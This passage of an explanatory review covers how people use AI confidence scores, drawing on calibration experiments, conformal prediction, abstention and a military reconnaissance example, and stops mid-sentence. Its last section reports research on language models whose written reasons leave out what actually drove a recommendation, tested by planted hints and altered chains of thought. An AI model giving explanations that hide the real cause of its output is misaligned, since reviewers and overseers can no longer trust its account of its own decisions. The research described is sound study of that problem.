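A low score is therefore most useful to someone who has other evidence. The duty officer at the camp can telephone the supply depot to ask about a late convoy. A reviewer who sees only the file the model processed may recognise that a recommendation is doubtful but be unable to improve on it.

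### Logic puzzles with high, medium and low confidence

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, reported a large benefit from confidence labels that fit the advice. Its 184 participants were given 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people alone had solved only about 26%.

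The researchers called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated suggestions, seven had miscalibrated ones, and the other five had suggestions that were labeled medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

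They also measured two kinds of harmful response, each as a ratio. *Automation bias* covers cases where the AI was wrong and the person had started out right. It is the ratio of how often people switched to a wrong answer to how often they kept the right one. *Conservatism bias* covers cases where the AI was right and the person had started out wrong. It is the ratio of how often people ended up wrong to how often they took the right advice. A ratio of 1 means the harmful and helpful responses were equally common, and a higher ratio is worse.

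| Puzzles | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Miscalibrated | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

The figures from Fregosi and colleagues don't support their conclusion that well-calibrated scores improve decisions and reduce both automation bias and conservatism, because the same cases appear in the table twice. Automation bias concerns only wrong advice, and the researchers classed wrong advice as miscalibrated whenever it was labelled high-confidence. The figures for miscalibrated and high-confidence advice are therefore both 0.46, and those for calibrated and low-confidence advice are both 0.14. The conservatism figures also come in nearly equal pairs.

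The experiment shows that people tend to follow advice labelled "high" and ignore advice labelled "low". They gain when the label fits the outcome, but when it doesn't, they follow wrong advice or ignore right advice. Following wrong advice did little harm here because people solved only a quarter of the puzzles alone, so they seldom had a right answer to give up.

Even a calibrated system is wrong on 20 of every 100 recommendations that it marks 80%, and the puzzle study would count these 20 as miscalibrated. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this confusion by using a separate term, confidence-correctness matching, for the fit between confidence and outcome in a single case.

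All 184 people in the puzzle study used the same poorly calibrated system. Its high and low confidence labels matched the outcome in only eight of 15 cases. The 20-point gain comes from selecting the cases where the label happened to match, which no designer can do in advance.

Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the eight calibrated puzzles may have been easier to improve on. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest random ordering and "probabilistic calibration" for future studies. A fair test would give different groups the same advice on the same puzzles and vary only the confidence labels.

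### The same accuracy with scores of 60%, 70% or 80%

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to recognise whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups of participants, but the confidence it showed averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants saw ten photographs to get used to the AI, without learning the right answers, and then judged 30 more.

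Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI noticed that the scores were off. Both groups trusted the AI about as much as the group shown scores that averaged 70%.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also revealed the right answer after each of the first ten photographs and the AI's accuracy at the end of that phase. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their decisions hardly improved:

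| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, users not told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Advice adopted, users told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Before anyone told them that the AI's confidence scores didn't match its accuracy, people accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. Both groups gained less from the AI than the group whose scores did match.

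Once people knew that the AI was overconfident, they accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. They should have subtracted ten points from each score and otherwise used the AI as the middle group did. People who learned that the AI was underconfident should have added ten points and followed it more, but they followed it only slightly more, and the difference was not statistically significant.

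People in both groups came to doubt the AI's accuracy, although it was 70% throughout. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge the AI as they would a coworker, so that overconfidence looks like arrogance and low confidence like a lack of skill.

The warning may have added to the overreaction, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Li and colleagues also ran the two experiments separately, so comparing people who knew with people who didn't is less reliable than comparing groups within one experiment.

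In these experiments, an AI counted as calibrated if its average confidence equaled its overall accuracy, which is a weaker requirement than the usual one. An AI that was right 70% of the time would meet it even if it gave 64% confidence to its right answers and 84% to its wrong ones (0.7 × 64 + 0.3 × 84 = 70), though its scores would be worse than useless. The experiments are therefore good evidence that scores ten points too high or too low can do harm, but they do not cover every way scores can be wrong.

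If a supplier knows that its confidence scores are ten points too high, it would do better to correct them than to warn users. An engineer can make the correction once, whereas every officer or nurse would have to make it for each recommendation.

### Learning to correct the scores from experience

People can learn to make the correction themselves if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots and an AI's claim about which colour had the most, then asked them whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 rounds, participants learned whether the AI had been right.

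| Type of confidence score | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with inflated or deflated scores as with the standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder to use, and 44% of the people who had them never really learned how.

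Li and Steyvers describe how people interpret a score with the equation

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the confidence on the screen and v is the chance that the person gives the AI of being right. The number b is her general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to changes in the score. With the average starting values they estimated (b = 0.60 and w = 0.69), people would read a score of 20% as a 41% chance, 50% as 65%, and 87% as 87%.

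After each round, b and w move in proportion to the person's surprise. Suppose she sees a confidence score of 87% and the AI turns out to be wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both numbers, b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.52, so she will read the next 87% as about 82%. If the AI is often wrong at high scores, these small steps add up to a correction.

The task was much easier to learn from than most real work. Someone who knew how the researchers had generated the scores could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and few real confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones so well. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a customer repays, and never learns whether the people he refused would have repaid. The duty officer may not see 50 alarms in a year.

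### Trust after five confident errors

Feedback can also make people too cautious. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people play a 60-round betting game. In each round, participants saw an invented question, an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, then learned the result.

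One group saw only ordinary rounds. The other saw ten ordinary rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more ordinary rounds. People in the first group bet 7 cents on average and judged correctly 89% of the time, compared with 5 cents and 78% in the second group.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows what people earned from the 19th round onwards, when the AI was behaving normally again in every group, and how well they judged its answers:

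| Confident errors | Later earnings | Correct judgements up to round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 72% | 84% |

One confident error did not significantly lower people's bets. After five, people could eventually tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as the group that had seen no confident errors, but they did not regain the confidence to act on that judgment and kept betting about 5.3 cents a round instead of 6.8.

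This caution seems reasonable, because nobody told participants that the errors were over. They also had reason to distrust very high scores, since the AI's confidence never went above 85% in ordinary rounds and any higher score came with a wrong answer.

The ordinary scores were also not calibrated in the strict sense, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call them calibrated. The AI was right in 70% of these rounds, but its confidence averaged only about 57%. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, since every answer scored above 55% was right and every answer scored below 45% was wrong. People did well with these scores, as they did with the deflated scores in the dots experiment.

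Correct answers given with very low confidence also reduced people's earnings. After five of those, people earned 4.2 cents a round, compared with 4.0 cents after five confident errors and 5.2 cents in the group that saw neither. Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics questions, or only in trivia questions, people bet less on both kinds afterwards. If a hospital uses one system for several tasks, a fault in one task could therefore make staff reject good advice in the others.

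### Confidence and explanations together

Many systems show an explanation beside the score. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, pooled data on 242 people from their loan experiment and a similar one on screening job applicants. Everybody saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and one of two kinds of explanation. Their statistical model implies these shares of correct decisions when the AI was right:

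| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or a summary of the model | 49% | 73% |
| Weight of each input in this case | 59% | 81% |

Confidence made more difference than the type of explanation, and the two effects were additive. But the AI was right in all these cases, so a correct decision means agreeing with it. The table would look the same if high scores and case-by-case explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right.

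Ruling that out requires knowing what people did when the AI was confident and wrong. Cau and Spano analyse only the wrong recommendations with low confidence, which left 133 decisions. They report that explanations of the individual case made people less likely to copy the error if they don't enjoy effortful thinking, and more likely if they do. The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.041). They also put the rate of copying between 11% and 28%, but their model implies at least 62% for the hiring task, and they don't explain the difference.

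In a question-answering game described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, which fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them. What the machine recommends also matters. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people in a lie-detection task wrongly rejected confident AI judgements that somebody was lying.

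### How sure people are of themselves

Someone deciding whether to follow a recommendation with a 70% confidence score also has to consider how likely she is to be right herself. If she is right 60% of the time on such cases but feels 90% sure, she will reject the advice even if she understands the score perfectly.

Ma and colleagues tried to correct people's confidence in their own answers, again with income predictions. They tested three methods: asking people to think of reasons they might be wrong, asking them to treat the answer as a bet, and showing them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. The first and third methods brought confidence closer to accuracy, but people found thinking of opposing reasons more demanding and liked it less. In another experiment, with an AI, correcting people's self-confidence improved their accuracy and reduced underreliance but not overreliance.

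The machine's certainty can also affect how sure people feel. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict made no difference. The effect is small, but it means a reviewer's feeling of certainty is not independent evidence for a recommendation.

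### Numbers, words and labels

Designers can show the same confidence as a percentage, a frequency, a word or a position on a coloured bar. These experiments used different formats, and none compared them directly. Fregosi and colleagues used labels because people interpret percentages differently, and noted that one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence while another had treated it as medium.

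People also disagree about what probability a word expresses. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "likely" for any probability from 66% to 100%. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), researchers asked 94 people to translate 14 expressions of uncertainty into numbers. Stronger expressions got higher numbers overall, so people roughly agree on the order of the words. But an officer can't tell from the word "likely" whether a recommendation is right two times in three or 19 times in 20.

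Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested whether people act differently when a probability is given in words instead of numbers. They gave 200 people lottery tickets that could win 200 pence and asked for the lowest price they would accept for them. Half saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and half as one of the IPCC's phrases, such as "likely". Those who saw words asked for less, at both medium and high chances of winning. Even those who had translated the phrase into the intended number asked for less, apparently because they could not be sure they had understood it correctly.

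No machine gave advice in this experiment, and selling a lottery ticket is very different from approving a treatment. If the result also holds for machine recommendations, people who read that a recommendation is "likely" to be right will follow it less often than they should.

Numbers can seem more precise than they are. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), listeners usually take round numbers such as 50 as approximate and numbers such as 52 as exact. "87% confident" may therefore sound measured to the nearest percentage point, even if the system has produced only a few dozen comparable alarms. Li and Steyvers rounded their scores to the nearest 10%, which would be less misleading in such a case.

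A confidence score can also mislead if it measures something other than the chance of being right. In their loan task, Cau and Spano calculated the score from the entropy of the model's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 61.6 as high. On the simplest scale of this kind, 100 × (1 − entropy), a prediction with a 90% chance of being right would get a score of 53. A loan officer who saw 53 without an explanation of the scale would probably think the model was almost guessing.

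Zhang and colleagues' wording avoids this problem by giving the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar people, which makes clear what the number counts and which cases it refers to. An organisation could add a label such as "high" for people in a hurry, as long as it also states the range of numbers the label covers.

Numbers also help someone who must answer for the decision. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research suggesting that forecasters prefer words partly because vague words protect their credibility when a forecast is wrong. If a supplier's system gives 200 recommendations a confidence score of 90% and 60 turn out to be wrong, its customers can show that the scores were too high. If the system had given only the label "high confidence", the supplier could reply that it never promised more than 70%.

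## Calibrated scores that still mislead

Even a calibrated score, one that matches how often the AI is right, can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision if it doesn't fit what she already knows. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved this for yes-or-no decisions.

### A doctor, a program and 200 patients

Suppose a hospital program estimates the chance that a patient has a bacterial infection. Sixty of the 100 patients it scored at 0.6 had an infection, as did 80 of the 100 it scored at 0.8. A doctor forms her own opinion at the bedside before she sees the score. Antibiotics are worth their risks only if the chance of infection is at least 70%.

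| Patients with an infection | Score of 0.6 | Score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts it | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Doctor suspects it | 20 of 50 (40%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| All patients | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

When she doubts that a patient has an infection, she should give antibiotics if the score is 0.6 and withhold them if it is 0.8. Hardly anyone would do that, because a higher score looks like a stronger reason to treat.

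This pattern could arise if the program used only body temperature and blood test results, which surgery can raise even without an infection. When the doctor doubts a high score, it is often because she knows the patient had surgery yesterday, and her doubt is usually justified. When she doubts a middling score, it is often because the patient looks well, but many of these patients are old, and old people can have a serious infection without looking ill.

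If treating a patient who has an infection earns 3 points and treating one who doesn't loses 7, treatment is worthwhile when the chance of infection is at least 70%. The best rule earns 190 points by treating the 50 patients with a score of 0.6 who she doubts are infected and the 60 with a score of 0.8 who she suspects are. If a higher score or a stronger suspicion of her own must never make her less willing to treat, the best rule treats only those 60 patients and earns 140 points, 50 fewer.

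In this table, the doctor's opinion is almost uninformative on average, since 71% of the patients she doubts have an infection, compared with 69% of those she suspects. The problem would remain if her opinion were more informative. If she had doubted only 20 of the patients at 0.6, and 16 of those had an infection, infection would be more common among the patients she suspects (71%) than among those she doubts (67%). She should still treat the patients she doubts at 0.6 but not those she doubts at 0.8.

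### When a score fits what the person knows

Let Y = 1 mean that the patient has an infection, b the program's score, and h the doctor's own confidence before she sees the score. The score is *aligned* with her confidence if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′)

If the doctor and the program are both at least as confident of infection in one group of patients as in another, infection must be at least as common in the first group. The *maximum alignment error* is the largest violation of this rule between any two groups. The violation is 0.20 between the two groups in which the doctor doubts infection. The largest violation in the table is 0.40, between the two groups with a score of 0.6, where infection is twice as common among the patients she doubts are infected as among those she suspects are.

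Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in infinitely many situations, every sensible decision rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and a good outcome is more likely when the person is more confident. A rule is sensible in their sense if more confidence, from the person or the machine, never makes the person less willing to act. The problem can occur even if the score is the exact probability given the machine's data, so a better model with the same data would not necessarily help. If the score is perfectly aligned, some sensible rule is also the best possible rule. If it is nearly aligned, some sensible rule loses at most an amount proportional to the misalignment.

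As a remedy, they propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The doctor would first enter whether she suspects an infection. If she doesn't, the program would show 80% where it used to show 60%, and 60% where it used to show 80%. She could then rightly follow the higher number.

This requires the doctor to commit to an opinion before she sees the score, which the duty officer at the camp has no time to do. The hospital also needs records of many earlier opinions and their outcomes, and a correction based on all its doctors may not suit this one. The new number already includes her opinion, so if she sees 80% and marks it down to 65% because of her doubts, she counts them twice. She may also find it awkward to explain the decision afterwards, since part of the reason for treating is a statistic about how often doubts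 like hers turn out to be wrong.

### Four tasks and a card game

To see whether this matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked at 15,063 recorded judgements by 471 people in the United States, who had dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed incomes. People gave their confidence in each judgement before and after seeing an AI's confidence. Whatever their initial confidence, they raised it more when the AI's was higher, as the theory expects a sensible person to do.

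The city task had only one violation of alignment, and it was also the only task in which people with the AI did better than the AI alone. That fits the theory, but the other tasks fit it less neatly. On AUC, the measure of ranking on which guessing scores 50%, these are the results for two of them:

| Task | Maximum alignment error | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
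| Paintings | 0.058 | 72.7% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Incomes | 0.298 | 77.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

Alignment was far worse for incomes than for paintings, yet people judging incomes came within a tenth of a point of the AI, while those judging paintings fell almost five points short. The tasks differ in too many other ways for a comparison of four to be conclusive, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask readers to treat the conclusion with caution until someone varies alignment within a single task.

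For *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated by design.

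Three groups of about 100 people used the same AI, but the game selected each group's 21 cards differently. The first group's cards were skewed towards the AI's confidence, which made alignment poor (a maximum error of 0.20). The second group's cards were skewed away from it (0.10), and the third group saw a fair sample (0.06). When their first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often than the first group, by at least 15 percentage points. They did one or two points worse than the first group when their first guess was already the best.

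Fifteen points is a large difference, but the groups differed in the cards they saw as well as in alignment. In the poorly aligned group, the cards tended to repeat the AI's error, so the AI would often agree with someone the cards had misled, or disagree only mildly. The result may mainly show that a second opinion helps more when it doesn't share your mistakes.

A fourth group tests the remedy more fairly. Its members saw cards chosen in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the scores using data from another 302 players. The maximum error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people ended up with the best guess about two percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. A hospital would have to decide whether a gain of two points justifies asking every doctor for an opinion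 before showing them each score.

### Learning when to follow an odd score

With enough experience, the doctor might discover that a 0.6 deserves more attention than a 0.8 when she has doubts. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, May 2026) works out how hard that is. It measures *regret*, the total benefit a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start.

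Suppose the doctor has four levels of confidence and the program shows ten different scores. Without alignment, she may have to learn separately what to do in each of the 40 combinations. In the worst case, her regret grows at least as fast as

√(4 × 10 × T)

With perfect alignment, she needs only one cut-off for each level of her own confidence, for example "if I doubt it, treat from 0.8". There is then a way of learning whose regret grows no faster than

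√(4 × T × log T)

The number of different scores no longer appears in the formula, so a finer scale need not slow learning. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so a hospital can't use them to calculate how many patients its doctors would need.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning programs on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Programs that assumed that higher scores mean better odds learned with less regret than one that made no such assumption, except on the income task, where alignment was worst. The programs learned from recorded decisions, and people may learn differently. In Li and Steyvers's dots experiment, many people never properly learned to use reversed scores.

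The learner must also find out the right answer every time. A doctor can do this by sending a sample to the laboratory whether or not she prescribes antibiotics, but a loan officer can't find out whether the people he refuses would have repaid.

### A fishing boat with a harpoon

The discussion so far has assumed that the score is calibrated for the kind of case on the screen, but military systems will often meet cases unlike any in their tests. At a 2019 conference, Brigadier General Ross Coffman proposed that all information from a machine should come with a "confidence factor", according to Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*. Ryan Close of the US Army's night vision laboratory warned at the same event that engineers cannot test an AI against everything that might happen, especially on a limited budget and schedule.

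*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, the white paper behind the camp example, gives an illustrative scenario of such a case. A submarine scans the surface through its periscope, and a classifier labels the ships but cannot determine whether one of them is civilian or military. The screen shows a warning and the possible consequences of a mistake in either direction (harm to the submarine or to civilians).

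The officer opens two heat maps, one for each label. The map for "military" highlights something at the front of the boat. He zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that this is a fishing boat, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

To show that the design is feasible, the engineers ran a real classifier on one specially chosen photograph of a whaling ship. It gave 28% to "training ship", which they count as rather civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military. They made the heat maps with a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the scores change. The harpoon had raised the military score, and the rigging had raised the civilian score.

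This is about as good as a post-hoc explanation can be, because the officer can check it by looking at the boat. But the map only showed him where to look, and he had to know what a harpoon is. The two scores also add up to 48%, so other types of ship account for more than half of the total. He needs to know whether the boat is military, and the sum of the scores for all military types would show that more directly than the top two scores.

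The more serious weakness is that the example depends on the classifier giving low scores. The white paper supposes that the classifier had not been trained on whaling ships and treats its low scores as a sign that its scores reflect its uncertainty, but one photograph cannot establish that. If the harpoon had raised the score for "patrol boat" to 90%, no warning would have appeared, and the officer would have had less reason to open the heat maps. Testing this would require showing the classifier many kinds of unfamiliar vessel and counting how many received a high score.

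### Showing the tested range beside the score

*Military AI*, an August 2026 opinion piece by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli, argues that a confidence score of 87% means almost nothing outside the range of situations in which engineers tested the system, although it looks the same on the screen as a score from within that range. To address this, Oktenli proposes showing every score with that range and a statement of whether the present case falls inside it. He wants the machine's authority to act to shrink automatically and pass to the human if the case falls outside the range or if confidence is too low for the stakes.

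At the camp, the screen might read "87%, tested on clear nights; visibility now 200 metres, not tested". This is much more useful than a bare 87%, and the officer could cite it in her report. The army could also require this display in a contract and check that the supplier had delivered it, whereas nobody can check whether people follow an instruction to trust the machine appropriately.

The camp's system only gives advice and has no authority to act, so it is less obvious what should shrink. Oktenli complains that people hand over the decision by deferring to a number. One answer would be to remove both the number and the recommendation in untested conditions and leave the officer with the live footage.

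Oktenli's proposal depends on a system detecting that it has left its tested range, but Oktenli does not explain how it would do so. Detection is easier for conditions that separate instruments can measure. Data from a visibility sensor, a clock and a record of the camera model can each be compared with the test log. Even then, five conditions at four levels each produce 1,024 combinations, and a system that passed its tests in fog and its tests at night may never have been tested in fog at night.

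An unfamiliar object is harder to detect than unfamiliar conditions, because the whaling ship might appear in perfect daylight with every instrument reading within the tested range. Engineers can have a program measure how much a new image differs from the training images, but somebody must decide which differences matter, and one as important as a harpoon occupies very few pixels. The submarine design relies on the classifier's own confidence, which is circular because the tested range is meant to show when that confidence is meaningless.

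A supplier also has reasons to set the range too wide or too narrow, since a wide range makes the product look capable and a narrow one protects the supplier if something goes wrong. A range that is too narrow also fills the screen with warnings that staff learn to ignore. The buyer could test the detector by feeding the system cases known to be outside the range and counting how many it flags.

### A set of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

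Instead of attaching a number to one answer, a system can list all the answers that remain plausible. *Conformal prediction* is a method of choosing the list, called a prediction set, so that it contains the right answer at a rate fixed in advance. It works with any classifier. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the basic version, which for a ship classifier and a 90% hit rate would go like this:

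1. Collect, say, 99 photographs of ships whose type is known and that played no part in training.
2. For each photograph, calculate 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the true type. A large result means that the classifier did badly.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. (The rank is 99 + 1, times 0.9, rounded up if necessary.) Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new ship, list every type for which 1 minus the score is below 0.85, which means every type with a score above 15%.

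For the boat in the periscope, the list would include "training ship" and "patrol boat". A clearer picture might leave only one type. The length of the list thus takes over the job of the confidence score. If α is the permitted error rate, here 0.1, the guarantee is

P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the raw scores aren't calibrated, but the new case and the 99 old ones must be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A ship in fog is not exchangeable with 99 ships in sunshine. Neither is the whaling ship if the classifier has no category for it, because then no list can contain the right answer. The guarantee therefore lapses in the same untested conditions that make a confidence score unreliable.

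Calibration can also fail in less dramatic ways. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* warns against treating several coughs from one person as separate cases. Ten recordings from each of 50 people still represent only 50 independent patients, and scores that are calibrated on those recordings may not be calibrated for a new patient.

The guarantee is an average over everybody, as Roth pointed out at the Army workshop. It is also an average over all the sets of calibration cases that the hospital or navy might have collected. In theory it holds for sets of any size, but a small, unrepresentative set can leave the true hit rate well below the target. With 19 cases and a target of 90%, there is about an 8% chance that the true hit rate is below 80%. With 999 cases, it will usually be within two points of the target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in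 Medical Applications* (2025) raises the concern that inexperienced clinicians will take the guarantee as permission to use too few cases.

### Whether the lists help people decide

Cresswell and colleagues gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, or sorting names in a sentence by type. One group had no help, another always saw the model's top three answers, and the third saw conformal sets, which averaged about 1.7 to 2.5 answers but contained the right answer about as often as the top three did.

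People shown conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks than people shown three fixed answers, but they were not consistently faster. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with three fixed answers. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer.

This is good evidence that a list of varying length is better than a fixed-length one. It doesn't show that a list is better than a score, because no group saw the model's top answer with its confidence. The model alone was right on 67% of the comments, so people would have done better by copying its answers.

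In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label photographs with no help, with the model's top answer and its score, with its top ten answers and their scores, or with a conformal prediction set. Some photographs were ordinary, and others had heavy artificial blur, frost or snow, which the model had not seen in training.

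On ordinary photographs, people given the sets did no better than people given scores, and sometimes did worse. On the spoiled photographs, the sets gave some advantage, especially when they were short. This second result is the closest to what an officer looking into fog would need. The sets grew longer on the spoiled photographs and still contained the right answer fairly often, even though the guarantee no longer applied. That happened to hold for this model and these kinds of damage. With a different change, the sets might stay short and leave out the right answer.

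The sets can also become useless. Even for ordinary photographs, the model's sets contained more than 60 of the 1,000 possible labels for nearly 5% of the images. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with labels that several experts gave to the same cervical cells. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, that a guaranteed hit rate has no clear connection to a decision-maker's goals. Suppose a doctor sees the list "pneumonia, heart failure". The chances could be 85% and 10%, or 48% and 47%, and the right treatment may depend on which. The doctor with the 70% rule for antibiotics needs a probability, which the list doesn't give her. She would do better with a list that also showed a calibrated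 chance for each answer.

### Giving no recommendation

For a yes-or-no question, a set that contains both answers doesn't help anyone choose between them. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* suggests treating such a set as a reason to test the patient again. A system can also *abstain*, withholding its recommendation when its confidence is low, as some decision trees do on difficult cases. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives a typical rule, in which the system calculates the entropy of its prediction, makes a recommendation if the entropy is below a threshold, and otherwise leaves the case to the clinician. For yes-or-no questions, a score of 0.8 has an entropy of 0.72 and a score of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97, so with an entropy threshold of 0.8 the system would make a recommendation only for the first.

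When the program abstains, the accountable person has no score to copy, which should make her look at the case. But a rule that uses the score to decide when to abstain also has the score's faults. In the hospital example, the program with this threshold would abstain for the patients at 0.6 whom the doctor doubts, although 80% of them need antibiotics. It would wrongly recommend treatment for those she doubts at 0.8. A classifier whose scores are too high in untested conditions will also fail to abstain there.

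There is little evidence on how people respond when an AI abstains. In 2022, Babbar and colleagues tested a scheme that left some cases to the human, but with only about 15 people per group. According to Cresswell and colleagues, they had also hand-picked the images to show the method at its best, which invalidated the method's guarantee.

Like a low score, abstention helps only a person who does better alone on the withheld cases or can get more information. The duty officer has little time to judge an alarm herself or find out more, so the camp would need a standing order for alarms without a recommendation, such as switching on the floodlights before sending armed soldiers. The screen should also state plainly that the system has no recommendation, or she might take the lack of one as reassurance, as some staff using Maven apparently did.

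## Language models that explain themselves and state their confidence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seldom withhold a recommendation unless someone designs them to. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model trained to continue text does not decline to continue by default. It will recommend an action, write several paragraphs of reasons and, if the user asks, state its confidence as a percentage.

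Suppose a health insurer has a language model read the files of nursing home patients and recommend whether to keep paying for their care. One file contains a supervisor's remark that the patient "seems ready to go home". The model recommends ending payment and gives as its reasons that she walked 20 metres on Tuesday and that her wound is healing. The medical director confirms both facts in the notes. But if the model would have recommended continued payment without the supervisor's remark, then the remark changed the recommendation and the explanation leaves it out.

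### Why the written reasons can leave out the cause

Most language models write one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. They calculate a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, choose one, and repeat. They write a recommendation and the reasons for it in this same way, without looking up what influenced the recommendation.

If the model writes "end payment" before its reasons, those reasons cannot have influenced the recommendation. They are text that fits a decision the model has already written.

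Many newer models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length. The model calculates its answer from a text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But that text also includes the supervisor's remark, which can affect the answer directly even if the reasoning never mentions it.

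Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, it did not depend on the reasoning. In these experiments, how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

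### Planting a hint

A more common test checks whether the reasoning admits an influence that the researchers planted themselves:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
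4. They check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is

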